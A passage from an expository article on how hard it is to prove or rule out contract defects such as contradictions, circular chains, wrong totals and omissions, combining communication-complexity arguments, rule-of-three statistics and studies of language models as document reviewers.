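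If one half is short, the prover can list its contents. For an amendment that denies ten facts, the prover needs 200 bits to show it doesn't conflict with an older contract, however long that contract is. If the first half is always one of a thousand standard forms, the prover can send the form's number in 10 bits, and Bob can look up the form.

If the authors agree before writing on a rule that assigns every topic to exactly one half, the prover doesn't have to send anything, and Alice and Bob only have to confirm that their own halves obey the rule. Rule books that grow over decades tend not to keep to such a division.

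## Which defects two passages can prove

Contracts can have defects other than contradictions. In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) had language models plant five kinds of defects in real contracts: inconsistencies between sections, omissions, misused terms, ambiguous wording and structural flaws such as broken cross-references. A critic can prove some defects by quoting two clauses. For others, the critic must make a claim about the whole document, and sometimes the defender can settle the matter with a quotation.

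To compare defects, we need two separate measures, both of which Kayal, Laplante and colleagues (2026) describe in *Certification complexity of Boolean functions*. If one person checks a text by looking up parts of it, a certificate is a set of parts that settles the answer whatever the other parts contain, and its size is the number of parts in the set. If two people each hold half of the text, a certificate is a rectangle, as before, and we count bits. Certifying a contradiction in the simplified contract takes only two clauses by the first measure and 22 bits by the second. Other defects also take few bits to certify but still require somebody to read every clause.

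### Direct contradictions

Pointing to two passages is useful only because there are so few of them. Tan and colleagues score the sentences a model offers as evidence of an inconsistency in three ways. A "hit" means that the list includes every sentence in the true evidence, precision is the share of listed sentences that belong to the true evidence, and recall is the share of the true evidence that the list includes. A model that listed every sentence in the document would always score a hit. But anyone could make the same list for a consistent document, so it doesn't show that the document is flawed, and the user would still have to do the whole search. In ContraDoc, one of their test collections, a flawed document has about 38 sentences and the answer key marks one as inconsistent, so a complete list would have a precision of around 3%. Since the key marks only one sentence, a model can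 also get full marks without naming the passage that the sentence contradicts.

Some contradictions involve more than two clauses. Suppose a building project lasts four weeks and five contractors each need one of those weeks. For every pair of contractors, a separate clause forbids the two from working in the same week, which makes ten clauses. The contractors can keep any nine of them by letting the remaining pair share a week, but they can't keep all ten. Someone who compared the clauses two at a time would find all 45 pairs compatible. He and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove that pairwise checks cannot certify consistency. They call a group like these ten clauses a minimal unsatisfiable subset, meaning that the claims cannot all be true but could be if we dropped any one of them. The shortest proof of this flaw must quote all ten clauses.

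An older method, QuickXplain, can find a group of conflicting claims by repeatedly splitting the document. If the judge is never wrong, finding a group of k claims among N takes a number of consistency checks proportional to k log N. However, in each check the judge must decide whether a large set of claims is consistent, which is itself a universal claim. He et al. used language models as judges on collections of about 30 claims that contained a few contradictory pairs. When asked to pick out the largest consistent set in one go, Claude Opus 4.6 kept 57% of the valid claims. With a procedure that first used QuickXplain to locate each conflict, it kept 97%.

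### Circular chains

A schedule contradicts itself if one clause puts step A before B, another puts B before C, and a third puts C before A. Any two of these clauses are compatible, so a critic has to quote all three. In general, the critic has to quote as many clauses as there are links in the shortest circular chain.

For a schedule of 1,000 steps, a prover can name three steps in 30 bits and use three more bits to show which half contains each link. Alice and Bob each add one bit to confirm, for a total of 35. Longer chains don't always need more bits. If Alice's half alone leads from A to M through a dozen intermediate steps, the prover can name just A and M and let Alice follow the links. But a judge who wants the proof written out still needs every clause in the chain.

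The defender also has a natural certificate, an order for carrying out all 1,000 steps. A valid order exists exactly when the schedule contains no circular chain, and Alice and Bob can each check the order against their own clauses. Naming one of the 1,000! possible orders takes 8,530 bits, since log₂(1,000!) ≈ 8,529.4.

A fooling set shows that the defender's 8,532 bits, including the two-bit check, are within two bits of the minimum. The set contains one schedule for each possible order, and both halves of the schedule give that order link by link. Any two of these schedules put some pair of steps in opposite orders, so combining the first half of one with the second half of the other creates a circular chain. Therefore, no two of the schedules can share a certificate.

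*Vertex Ordering Problems in Directed Graph Streams* (2021) shows that a single reader who goes through the schedule once cannot reliably detect circular chains with a memory much smaller than the schedule itself. *Streaming Verification for Graph Problems* (Chakrabarti, Ghosh and Thaler, 2020) adds a prover who supplies a proof at the end, and lets the reader make random choices and accept a small risk of error. If a schedule of n steps can have clauses about a large share of all pairs of steps, the length of the proof times the reader's memory must be at least proportional to n². The paper's scheme reaches this limit, apart from logarithmic factors, so a reader with a tenth of the memory needs a proof about ten times as long.

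Looking at only part of the schedule doesn't help much either. In *Near-Linear Lower Bounds for Testing Directed Acyclicity*, Czumaj, Peng and Wang (2026) consider a checker who can look up which steps must follow a given step, but not which must precede it. The checker only has to distinguish schedules with no circular chain from those that would need many deletions to remove every such chain. They prove that for any exponent below 1, some version of this task requires a number of look-ups that grows at least as fast as n, the number of steps, raised to that power.

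### Wrong totals

He and colleagues also describe a chain in which every claim matters. In a contract version, two inspectors share a project with many stages. For each stage, a clause says whether the next stage keeps the same inspector or switches to the other, and a final clause requires the last inspector to be the same as the first. These clauses are consistent exactly when the number of switches is even. Without any one clause, the rest can all be true, so a critic would have to quote every clause to prove a contradiction. But Alice and Bob can settle the question with two bits and no prover. Alice tells Bob whether her half has an even or odd number of switches, and he replies with the verdict.

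Totals work in much the same way, because partial sums combine. Suppose each of 2,000 clauses sets a whole-dollar payment of up to $1 million, and the contract also states the total. Alice adds up her 1,000 payments and sends Bob the subtotal, which takes 30 bits because it is at most $1 billion. Bob adds his own payments, compares the result with the stated total and sends back a one-bit verdict. These 31 bits prove whether the total is right. Doubling the number of clauses would add only one bit.

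Proving that the total is right takes at least 30 bits, because two contracts with the same total but different subtotals cannot share a certificate. Proving that it is wrong takes only about 8 bits, including the check. Bob can work out what Alice's subtotal would have to be for the total to be right, so the prover only has to name one binary digit where her actual subtotal differs.

Proving that the stated total is wrong, though, generally requires going through all 2,000 payments, and so does proving that it is right. If the total is too high by five dollars, any unread clause might contain the missing five dollars.

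Counts, maximums and minimums combine as easily as sums. Calculating an average takes the sum and the count from each half. The medians of the two halves aren't enough to calculate the overall median payment, but if the contract states a median, Alice and Bob can check it by counting how many of their payments are above and below it.

### Omissions

Roy Choudhury and colleagues cite a dispute between the construction company Perini and a hotel and casino. Perini's contract omitted a waiver of consequential damages, meaning indirect losses such as lost profits, and the omission led to a liability of $14.5 million, more than twenty times the fee for the work. A defender can show that a contract contains such a waiver by pointing to one clause, but a critic can show that it is missing only by accounting for the entire contract. The same is true of a claim that the contract never defines a term,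 which the critic can prove only by accounting for all 2,000 clauses.

The critic's extra work is all reading, so this reversal disappears when we count bits of communication instead. Alice and Bob can each say in one bit whether their half defines "Trademarks", so two bits settle the question either way.

If a contract needs many definitions, both sides have more to do. Kayal and colleagues discuss a function called Tribes, which is 1 if every block of a bit string contains at least one 1. Here each block stands for a term, and each bit records whether a given clause defines that term. If the parties agree that 50 terms need definitions, the defender has to point to 50 clauses, one for each term. The critic can choose a single term but still has to show that none of the 2,000 clauses defines it.

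The defender's advantage depends on that agreed list. If the claim is instead that the contract defines every term it uses, any unread clause might use a term outside the list, so the defender has to read everything too. This is set disjointness again. With n possible terms, the critic needs about log₂ n bits to name one that Alice's half uses and neither half defines, while the defender may need n bits.

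A well-organised contract can make an omission easy to prove. Suppose a contract keeps all its definitions in one alphabetical list. If "Warranty" comes directly after "Territory", those two entries prove that the contract doesn't define "Trademarks".

Language models are also worse at detecting missing content than wrong content. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) removed, added or altered one fact in clinical notes, then tested whether a model would score the flawed note below the intact one (50% by chance). Across eight ways of asking, the success rate was 79–94% for added or altered facts and 50–63% for omissions. Fox and colleagues suggest that this is because an omission leaves no text for the model to check.

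Fox and colleagues got better results by first listing the facts in the transcript of the consultation and then asking about each one separately. This flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the intact notes. A single prompt that told the model to follow the same steps flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the intact ones. The best of the original eight designs flagged only 8.3% and 6.5%, respectively, but those designs also gave the model no room to reason before answering. The list of facts serves the same purpose as the agreed list of 50 terms, but a contract has no transcript from which to compile one. It isn't clear that people have the same weakness. In a study that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors who reviewed AI-drafted messages caught omissions about as often as other errors, between a quarter and a third of each.

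Other tests, mostly of older models, support the same conclusion. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), Qwen2.5 models reviewed lists of acceptable answers and caught 71–86% of the wrong entries. The two smaller models restored only 10–15% of the missing ones. The largest restored 37.5%, but it also proposed more than five additions for each list that was already complete. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that models were poor at spotting even simple deletions, and it warns that spotting these wouldn't show that a model can notice missing evidence or missing steps in an argument.

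### Contradictions that another passage might remove

In the simplified contract, nothing can resolve a conflict between two clauses. In an ordinary contract, a third clause may contain an exception, limit one of the rules to certain people, or specify which rule takes priority. The critic must then claim that two clauses conflict and that no passage reconciles them, which is an existential claim with a universal claim inside it. The defender can refute this by pointing to one passage that reconciles the pair, but the critic has to account for the whole contract to prove it.

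The number of bits may not change even if some clauses make exceptions for particular numbered facts. When the prover sends "48,310", Alice answers yes only if her half asserts that fact and contains no exception for it, and Bob does the same for his half's denial. They still need only 22 bits, but each now has to read a whole half before answering. This method fails if an exception depends on clauses in both halves. For example, Alice's half might exempt "Affiliates" while Bob's half defines who the affiliates are, so neither could tell alone whether the exception applies. And if an exception has exceptions of its own, the defender's single pointer may not settle whether it applies.

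Definitions can also change what a quoted clause means, so a judge shown only two clauses may misread them. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a distribution agreement that uses "Trademarks" to mean only the names in an exhibit. Another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks, and a reader who sees only that clause will probably think it covers similar names too. In tests with an invented vocabulary, GPT-6 Astra got 36.5% of questions about redefined common words wrong when it couldn't see the definitions, compared with 4.2% for words in their usual meaning. Supplying the definition fixed most errors with the invented vocabulary but only about half of those with real contracts. The contract results are less certain because a language model wrote the answer key, and when two other models checked 20 of its answers,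 they both agreed with only 13.

It can even be unclear whether an exception counts as a contradiction. *LegalWiz* (Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues, 2025) lists "Applies globally" and "Applies only to APAC" as an example of a contradiction between a general and a specific statement. Sami and colleagues' classification requires the specific provision to contradict the general rule, not merely narrow it.

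### How much context CLASH needs

Experiments with CLASH, Sami and colleagues' contradiction-finding program, show how much the surrounding text matters. One test used the local government body's 100 policies, whose 1,755 clauses make more than 1.5 million pairs. For each clause, a language model first wrote a sentence explaining what the clause does and whom it applies to, and an imaginary clause that would contradict it. The program then looked for real clauses that resembled either the original clause or the imaginary one, and kept the best 25 matches for each. This left about 31,000 different pairs. GPT-5 mini screened them and kept 490, including 92 of the 100 contradictions Sami and colleagues had planted.

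In the second stage, a stronger model judged each remaining pair. When GPT-5.1 saw only the two clauses, it confirmed 81 of the planted contradictions and raised 29 false alarms. When it also saw the five clauses on either side of each, it confirmed 76 and raised 5 false alarms. On the University of South Florida's regulations, the added context cut false alarms from 29 to 6, and the model confirmed 43 of 50 contradictions either way.

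CLASH examines two clauses along with the five on either side of each, which is at most 22 clauses out of 1,755. It therefore checks only whether something nearby reconciles the pair. This works fairly well because drafters often put an exception right after the rule, but it would miss an exception in another policy.

Showing the model more text also gives it more grounds for dismissing a real conflict. Of the 24 planted contradictions that GPT-5.1 missed when it had the surrounding clauses, 16 had reached the model, which rejected them, usually because it judged that the two clauses covered different situations. When Sami and colleagues gave the judge tools to search for more evidence, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.84 to 0.69 on the local government policies. They suggest that the wider search turned up unrelated material that the model used to dismiss conflicts.

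As a baseline, Sami and colleagues gave Mistral Large and Llama-4-Maverick each policy in full and asked for every contradiction within it. The two models found more than 90% of the planted contradictions, but less than 14% of what they reported was correct. Their F1 scores were between 0.20 and 0.23, compared with 0.64 to 0.81 for CLASH on the same contradictions. The comparison covers only contradictions within a single policy, because the models were never given two policies together.

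Nobody planted the five conflicts that CLASH found in the university's and the Defense Department's rules. Four models voted on the candidate conflicts, and Sami and colleagues then checked those that passed against the original documents. Besides the conflicts over grievances and hiring priority, they found two university policies that require different forms for the same discrimination report, and two Defense Department volumes that set different performance standards for a bonus. The fifth is within a single university regulation, which says people must be in pay status to get any pay increase but guarantees those who return from unpaid leave the mandatory increases they missed. A lawyer might well call the second rule an exception to the first, which would remove the contradiction.

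Apart from those five, the evidence for CLASH on workplace rules comes from contradictions that Sami and colleagues wrote, which may differ from those that accumulate over years of revision. The planted contradictions aren't necessarily easier to find, since human reviewers of the *LegalWiz* documents detected only 43% of them. The scoring may also slightly overstate CLASH's performance, because it didn't count pairs that wrongly matched a planted clause with an unrelated one as false alarms. Newer models than GPT-5.1, including the GPT-6 Astra that Wu and Xiao tested, might do much better than the baseline when given whole documents.

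The table compares the five defects for a contract of 2,000 clauses, half of them with Alice and half with Bob. The figures for circular chains assume a chain of three links in a schedule of 1,000 steps, and those for omissions assume that everyone agrees which definition the contract needs.

| Defect | Clauses needed to prove it | Clauses needed to prove its absence | Bits needed to prove it | Bits needed to prove its absence |
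|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contradiction | 2 | 2,000 | 22 | about 2,000 |
| Circular chain | 3 | 2,000 | 35 | about 8,500 |
| Wrong total | 2,000 | 2,000 | about 8 | about 30 |
| Missing definition | 2,000 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Contradiction that no exception removes | 2,000 | 2,000 | 22 | about 2,000 |

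## What a search that finds nothing shows

Suppose a program reads the whole 2,000-clause contract and reports that it found no contradictions. This report is statistical evidence that the contract is consistent, but it is not a consistency certificate, because the program would have produced the same report if it had overlooked a contradiction. The strength of the evidence depends on the program's recall, the share of existing contradictions that it finds. Readers can't infer recall from the report, because a program that finds 1% of contradictions would word it the same way as one that finds 99%.

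### Checking pairs at random

The simplest search picks pairs of clauses at random and compares them. The contract has 1,999,000 pairs. Suppose that exactly one is contradictory, and that a reviewer checks 10,000 different pairs without misjudging any. The chance that the contradictory pair is among them is

10,000 / 1,999,000 ≈ 0.5%.

At ten seconds per pair, this search takes about 28 hours and almost always finds nothing. Skipping pairs that lie within the same half of the document raises the chance of finding the contradiction only to 1%. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to check 95% of the pairs.

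Random checks work much better when contradictions are common. If the second half denied every fact that the first half asserts, there would be 1,000 contradictory pairs, and 10,000 checks would find at least one of them more than 99% of the time. A search that finds nothing can therefore rule out a high rate of contradictions. If a share p of all pairs is contradictory, the probability that s random checks find nothing is about (1 − p)ˢ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/s, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If s checks find nothing, we can say with 95% confidence that the rate of contradictory pairs is below about 3/s, meaning that any higher rate would have produced this result less than 5% of the time.

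Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how common something could be when a search has found no examples of it. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder for surgeons, takes the rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley about what a run of operations without complications can show. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, applies it to proofreading. Someone who finds no typos in 20 pages can estimate that fewer than 15% of pages have one. After 200 clean pages the figure falls to 1.5%, but it never reaches zero.

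For 10,000 clean pairs, the bound is 0.03%, which still allows for about 600 contradictory pairs in the contract. That may be enough to support a claim that allows a few errors, but a consistent contract can't have any. For 3/s to fall below one pair in 1,999,000, the reviewer would need about six million checks, three times as many as there are pairs. The formula is too pessimistic by then because it doesn't account for how much of the contract the reviewer has already covered. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city where 99% of residents report no burglaries, which is much better evidence than the same report from 10% of them.

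The rule of three also assumes that the reviewer recognises every contradictory pair in the sample. If they recognise only a share r of them, the bound rises to 3/(rs), which would be about 5.3/s if r were 57%. When a drug trial has found no adverse effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thorough the detection methods were, as well as how many patients the trial included and for how long.

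In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an AI judge reviewed 100 rounds of work by AI agents that carry out transactions, and it flagged none. If the judge were perfect, the rule of three would put the share of flawed rounds below about 3%. But human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in the same rounds. The judge caught none of them, so the rule of three puts its recall below 13%.

### From recall to a probability

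The reader of a clean report usually wants to know how likely this contract is to contain a contradiction. The answer depends partly on how likely a contradiction was before the search. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, recommend basing this prior probability on everything already known. They found that priors meant to express ignorance can lead to conflicting conclusions when the observed count is zero, and that deliberately cautious bounds may result in worse decisions later.

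Suppose the contract is equally likely to have one contradiction or none. Suppose also that the search has 76% recall, as CLASH with GPT-5.1 did on the local government policies, and raises no false alarms. Out of 200 such contracts, 100 have a contradiction, and the search misses it in 24 of them. The search also finds nothing in the 100 consistent contracts, so the chance that a contradiction remains after a search finds nothing is 24/124, or about 19%.

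The models that Sami and colleagues tested found 82–94% of the planted contradictions within a single policy but only 55–59% of those between two policies. At 57% recall, 43 of 143 reports of no contradiction (30%) would be wrong.

A search that finds nothing multiplies the odds that the document contains a contradiction by the share of contradictions that the search misses. The table shows the results for three prior probabilities, with the random check of 10,000 pairs in the second column.

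| Chance of a contradiction before the search | After a clean search with 0.5% recall | With 57% recall | With 76% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 5% | 3% |
| 50% | 50% | 30% | 19% |
| 90% | 90% | 79% | 68% |

The same figures apply if the program raises false alarms, as long as a reviewer correctly dismisses them all. They also depend on the contract having at most one contradiction. If it had three, and a search with 76% recall had an independent 24% chance of missing each, the search would miss all three only 1.4% of the time. A clean search is therefore much better evidence that a contract doesn't have many contradictions than that it has none.

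The hardest part is choosing which recall figure to use. For *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (Lovering, Ebner and colleagues, 2026), financial experts inserted an inconsistency into each of 375 test documents, mostly financial reports, economic analyses and non-fiction books. GPT-5 found 64% of the inconsistencies. According to Kensho's *Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?* (2026), the newer GPT-5.5 found 76%, but its recall ranged from 92% on government labour statistics reports to 60% on bond disclosures, which are about twelve times as long on average. If a document is as likely as not to contain a contradiction before the search, and GPT-5.5 finds nothing, the chance that it contains one falls to 7% for a labour report and 29% for a bond disclosure.

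Recall on inserted flaws may also be a poor guide to recall on real ones. Lovering and colleagues collected 45 financial reports in which analysts had already found real inconsistencies, mostly in long tables. The best models found only 7–11% of these. At 11% recall, a search that finds nothing would lower the chance of a contradiction from 50% to 47%. The models did better on research papers whose authors had later corrected an inconsistency, finding 12 of 25.

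A human review that finds no flaws may also have missed some. Lovering and colleagues judged that 136 of GPT-5's 196 suggestions on 50 research papers were real inconsistencies that the papers' authors had missed. They also found five more by running models on drafts of their own paper.

### Searching again

Repeating a clean search helps only if the second search can catch what the first one missed. If each search has 76% recall and their misses are independent, two searches together miss a contradiction only 6% of the time, so a second clean search would lower the chance that one remains from 19% to about 5%. But if a program always detects conflicting deadlines and never detects conflicts over who has the final say, it will miss the same contradictions on every run, and repeating the search won't lower the chance that one remains.

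CLASH's design has a blind spot of this kind. In the test on local government policies, its first stage discarded 8 planted contradictions, and rerunning the second-stage judge cannot recover them.

Tests on software show how quickly the gains from repeating a search shrink. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had a language model review 110 defective programs eight times each. *GUITAR-Bench* (2026) ran AI agents four times through applications with planted defects. The table's last column shows what recall would have been if every defect were equally easy to find and the misses were independent.

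| Search | Recall of one run | Recall of all runs together | Recall if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong, eight readings | 10.7% | 30.0% | 60% |
| *GUITAR-Bench*, four runs with a DeepSeek model | 21.1% | 35.8% | 61% |
| *GUITAR-Bench*, four runs with a GLM model | 24.7% | 45.3% | 68% |

The eighth reading in Dong's test still added about two percentage points, but repetition also produced false alarms. Across the eight readings, 16.0% of the correct programs were flagged at least once. A second model, which Dong ran with its randomness turned off, changed its verdict between readings on only 3 of the 110 defective programs.

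Switching to a different model should help more. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tests language models as reviewers of hardware designs, recommends combining different models rather than asking one repeatedly. In Lovering and colleagues' test, seven commercial models together found 79% of the inserted inconsistencies, compared with 64% for the best model alone. But different models also tend to miss the same things, and all seven missed the inconsistency in 78 of the 375 documents. If their misses had been independent, this would have happened in only about 3 documents, or about 11 after allowing for some kinds of document being harder than others. The median length of those 78 documents was nearly three times that of the rest.

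Sometimes the text doesn't contain the information a reviewer needs to find a flaw. In Dong's study, three groups of models missed 57 of the defective programs in every reading. Two AI raters later agreed that in 44 of these cases, the written specification didn't settle what the program was supposed to do. More readings of the same specification are unlikely to help much in those cases.

### Contradictions in Wikipedia

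Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, combined random sampling with an imperfect search. They drew 700 facts at random from the English Wikipedia of November 2024, and their program CLAIRE searched the rest of the encyclopedia for passages that contradicted each one. CLAIRE flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed that 23 were inconsistent with another passage. That is 3.3% of the sample, with a margin of error of 1.7 percentage points at 99% confidence.

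Each confirmed case comes with evidence that anyone can check. In one example from the study, the article on Oscar Niemeyer gives the architect Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29, but Costa's own article gives his date of birth as 27 February 1902, which would make him 34.

The 3.3% is only a lower bound because CLAIRE may have missed contradictions. The manual check covered only the 44 facts it flagged, so any contradictory fact among the other 656 was counted as consistent. If CLAIRE found 76% of the contradictions, for example, the 23 confirmed cases would mean the sample contained about 30, or 4.3%.

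The margin of error covers only the random variation from sampling 700 facts, not the inconsistencies CLAIRE missed. The true rate could therefore be higher than the upper end of the range, 5.0%, while the lower end, 1.6%, is a cautious minimum. The same applies to the estimate of 37.6 to 121.9 million inconsistent facts in the whole encyclopedia. Bayer (2025) used the middle of that range in the title *At least 80 million inconsistent facts on Wikipedia*, but "at least 38 million" would have been safer.

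Semnani and colleagues also built a test set called WikiCollide, with 955 facts that people labelled as consistent or inconsistent. The annotators could show contradicting passages for each of the 331 inconsistent facts. They labelled the other 624 consistent after reviewing an average of 21 passages per fact that might have contradicted it and finding that none did. Semnani and colleagues acknowledge that it is infeasible to prove that nothing in Wikipedia contradicts a fact, and they describe the "consistent" labels as strong verification rather than a gold standard.

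About 35% of the facts in WikiCollide are inconsistent, but as Bayer points out, the selection was deliberately biased and doesn't represent Wikipedia. Semnani and colleagues began with 89,300 facts from important articles and discarded every fact for which an automatic search found no sign of a contradiction. That left 1,880, from which they removed those that didn't faithfully reflect their source paragraphs.

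The best automatic system on the WikiCollide test facts was CLAIRE running on GPT-4o, with an AUROC of 75.1%. Two simpler systems scored 73.0% and 72.2%. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a system gives a randomly chosen inconsistent fact a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen consistent one. Guessing would score 50% and a perfect ranking 100%.

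Recall depends on how suspicious a fact must look before the system flags it, so AUROC doesn't determine it. At the threshold Semnani and colleagues used, CLAIRE's accuracy and F1 score imply that it caught about 168 of the 196 inconsistent test facts, or 86%, but also flagged about 119 of the 282 consistent ones. The 86% can't be used to correct the 3.3% estimate for Wikipedia, because the selection had already removed the contradictions an automatic search was most likely to miss.

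The models in these tests date from 2024 and early 2025. GPT-5.5's improvement over GPT-5 on inserted inconsistencies suggests that newer models would also do better on WikiCollide. But the "consistent" labels limit how well the test can measure this, because a model would lose marks for finding a real contradiction outside the passages the annotators reviewed.

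## What random checks and interactive provers change

Checking random pairs of clauses gives only weak evidence that a contract is consistent, because one contradictory pair among two million is easy to miss. Random checks work much better for some other universal claims. Suppose Alice has the main text, Bob has an appendix meant to repeat it exactly, and both documents are a million bits long. A certificate that the two are identical needs a million bits, because the possible pairs of identical copies form a fooling set. Swapping the second copies of any two pairs produces copies that differ.

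Forty bits are enough if Alice and Bob accept a tiny risk of error. They toss a coin for each of the million positions, and each counts the 1s in their own copy at the positions that came up heads. Alice then tells Bob whether her count is odd or even. Identical copies always give the same answer. If the copies differ somewhere, the coin for that position determines whether their answers agree, whatever the other coins show. Each round therefore exposes a difference with probability 1/2, and 40 rounds all miss it about once in a trillion attempts.

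The 40 answers are a fingerprint of the copy. Changing a single bit of the copy changes about half of them, whereas comparing 40 random positions would almost certainly miss the change. Two different copies can occasionally share a fingerprint, so it is not a certificate. Anyone who knew the coin tosses in advance could also forge an appendix to match the fingerprint.

This method assumes that both readers see the same coin flips. If they don't, Alice can make a fingerprint from a polynomial. She uses her million bits as its coefficients, picks a random number r, and sends Bob r and the polynomial's value at r. To keep the numbers small, they both use remainders after division by a fixed prime. With a 40-bit prime, the message takes 80 bits. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so different copies would pass less than once in a million attempts.

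Fingerprints don't work for detecting contradictions. Let aᵢ be 1 if Alice's half asserts fact i and 0 otherwise, and let bᵢ be 1 if Bob's half denies fact i and 0 otherwise. The number of contradictions is then a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ. When comparing copies, each reader can add up their own bits separately, but each term in this sum is the product of a bit only Alice knows and a bit only Bob knows.

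Bala Kalyanasundaram and Georg Schnitger proved in 1987 that set disjointness takes a number of bits proportional to n even if the readers may be wrong a third of the time. Alexander Razborov later simplified the proof. When each half has only 1,000 facts, a randomized protocol by Johan Håstad and Avi Wigderson needs a number of bits proportional to that count, so it saves at most a logarithmic factor over sending Alice's whole set.

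### One message from a prover

A prover and random checks together can do more than either alone. In a Merlin–Arthur (MA) protocol, the prover, Merlin, sends one message, and then Alice and Bob, who together play Arthur, toss coins and talk to each other. Under the usual conditions, given in *Pseudodeterminism and MA ≠ NP^BPP in Communication Complexity* (Watson, 2026), some message makes them accept a true claim with probability at least 2/3, and no message makes them accept a false claim with probability above 1/3. They can make both kinds of error as rare as they like by repeating the check.

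Hartmut Klauck proved in 2003 that an MA protocol for set disjointness needs at least a constant times √n bits. *BQP^cc is not contained in MA^cc* (2026) builds on his argument to show that some questions require little communication when readers exchange quantum messages but a lot in any MA protocol.

Suppose the prover sends a bits and each check takes q bits. Alice and Bob can repeat the check with the same message and new coins until they accept a false claim with probability well below 1/2ᵃ, which takes about a repetitions, or aq bits. There are only about 2ᵃ possible messages, so at least one works for about one in 2ᵃ of the consistent contracts. Alice and Bob could agree on that message in advance and do without the prover. Their check would accept a small share of the consistent contracts and a much smaller share of the contradictory ones. Razborov's proof shows that even this takes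 a number of bits proportional to n. So aq must be at least proportional to n, which means a and q can't both be much smaller than √n.

According to Gavinsky (2021), in *The layer complexity of Arthur-Merlin-like communication*, a number of researchers believed that the true cost was proportional to n. They were surprised when Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson found a protocol in 2008 that needs only about √n · log n bits. For a million facts, it works as follows:

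1. Everyone arranges the facts in a grid with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and numbers the columns from 0 to 999.
2. For each row, Alice finds the polynomial of degree at most 999 that equals 1 at the number of every column whose fact her half asserts, and 0 at the other column numbers. Bob does the same for the facts his half denies.
3. The prover multiplies Alice's polynomial for each row by Bob's, adds up the 1,000 products, and sends the resulting polynomial. Its degree is at most 1,998, and its value at each column number is the number of contradictions in that column.
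4. Alice and Bob check that the polynomial they received is zero at all 1,000 column numbers.
5. They pick a random number r. Alice sends Bob the values of her 1,000 polynomials at r. He multiplies each by the value of his own polynomial for that row, adds up the products, and accepts if the total equals the value of the prover's polynomial at r.

The fifth step is a fingerprint test of whether the prover sent the right polynomial. If the contract contains a contradiction, the right polynomial isn't zero at every column number, so a prover can pass the fourth step only by sending a different one.

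For example, four facts can be arranged in a two-by-two grid, with facts 1 and 2 in the first row and facts 3 and 4 in the second. Facts 1 and 3 are then in column 0, and facts 2 and 4 are in column 1.

| | Consistent contract | Contradictory contract |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's half asserts | facts 1 and 4 | facts 1 and 4 |
| Bob's half denies | facts 2 and 3 | facts 2 and 4 |
| Alice's row polynomials | 1 − z and z | 1 − z and z |
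| Bob's row polynomials | z and 1 − z | z and z |
| Sum of the products | 2z − 2z² | z |
| Value at columns 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 1 |

For the contradictory contract, an honest prover would have to send the polynomial z, which has the value 1 at column 1 and so reveals the contradiction over fact 4. Suppose a dishonest prover instead sends 2z − 2z², which passes the fourth step because it is zero at both columns. Alice and Bob then pick r = 5, and Alice sends the values −4 and 5. Bob calculates (−4 × 5) + (5 × 5) = 5, but the prover's polynomial gives 10 − 50 = −40, so they reject. If they use remainders after division by 101, the lie succeeds only when r is 0 or 51, a 2 in 101 chance. The prover must send the polynomial before Alice and Bob pick r, because a prover who knew r in advance could choose a false polynomial with the right value there.

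For a million facts, Alice and Bob can use the prime 1,048,573, so every number fits in 20 bits. The prover's polynomial has 1,999 coefficients, which take 39,980 bits. Alice's 1,000 values take 20,000 bits, and sending r and the verdict takes another 21. The total is 60,001 bits, while an error-free certificate can need a million. The chance of accepting a contradictory contract is at most 1,998 in 1,048,573, or about 0.2%. The prover could save another 20,000 bits by sending values of the polynomial instead of coefficients and leaving out the 1,000 values that have to be zero.

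None of this helps with the contract of 2,000 clauses, because Alice can list her 1,000 facts in 20,000 bits, or in 11,400 with the more efficient numbering. The protocol becomes useful for longer contracts. With 100,000 clauses in each half, Alice's whole set takes about 469,000 bits and an error-free consistency certificate takes about 200,000, but the polynomial protocol still takes about 60,000.

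### Proofs for a reader with little memory

The same protocol works for a single reader who reads a long document once with little memory. The reader first picks r in secret. For each row of the grid, they store only the value at r of the polynomial for the assertions read so far, and update it whenever a clause asserts a fact in that row. For each denial in the second half, they add the appropriate product to a running total. At the end, they compare this total with the value at r of the polynomial that the prover supplies.

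The square grid requires a memory of about 1,000 numbers and a proof of about 2,000. With 100 rows and 10,000 columns, the memory falls to about 100 numbers, but the proof grows to about 20,000. With 10,000 rows and 100 columns, the memory is about 10,000 numbers and the proof about 200. In all three cases, the memory size multiplied by the proof length is about two million.

Klauck's argument shows that no other method can do much better. If the reader's memory holds v bits halfway through, Alice could do the first half of the reading and send those v bits to Bob, who would do the rest. This would be an MA protocol, so the length of the proof times v must be at least proportional to n. Chakrabarti and colleagues' lower bound for schedules has the same form, with n² instead of n.

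### Letting the prover answer questions

Communication falls much further if Alice and Bob can question the prover repeatedly. They use the sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan introduced around 1990. The protocol checks a claim about a very long sum, such as the claim that a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ is zero.

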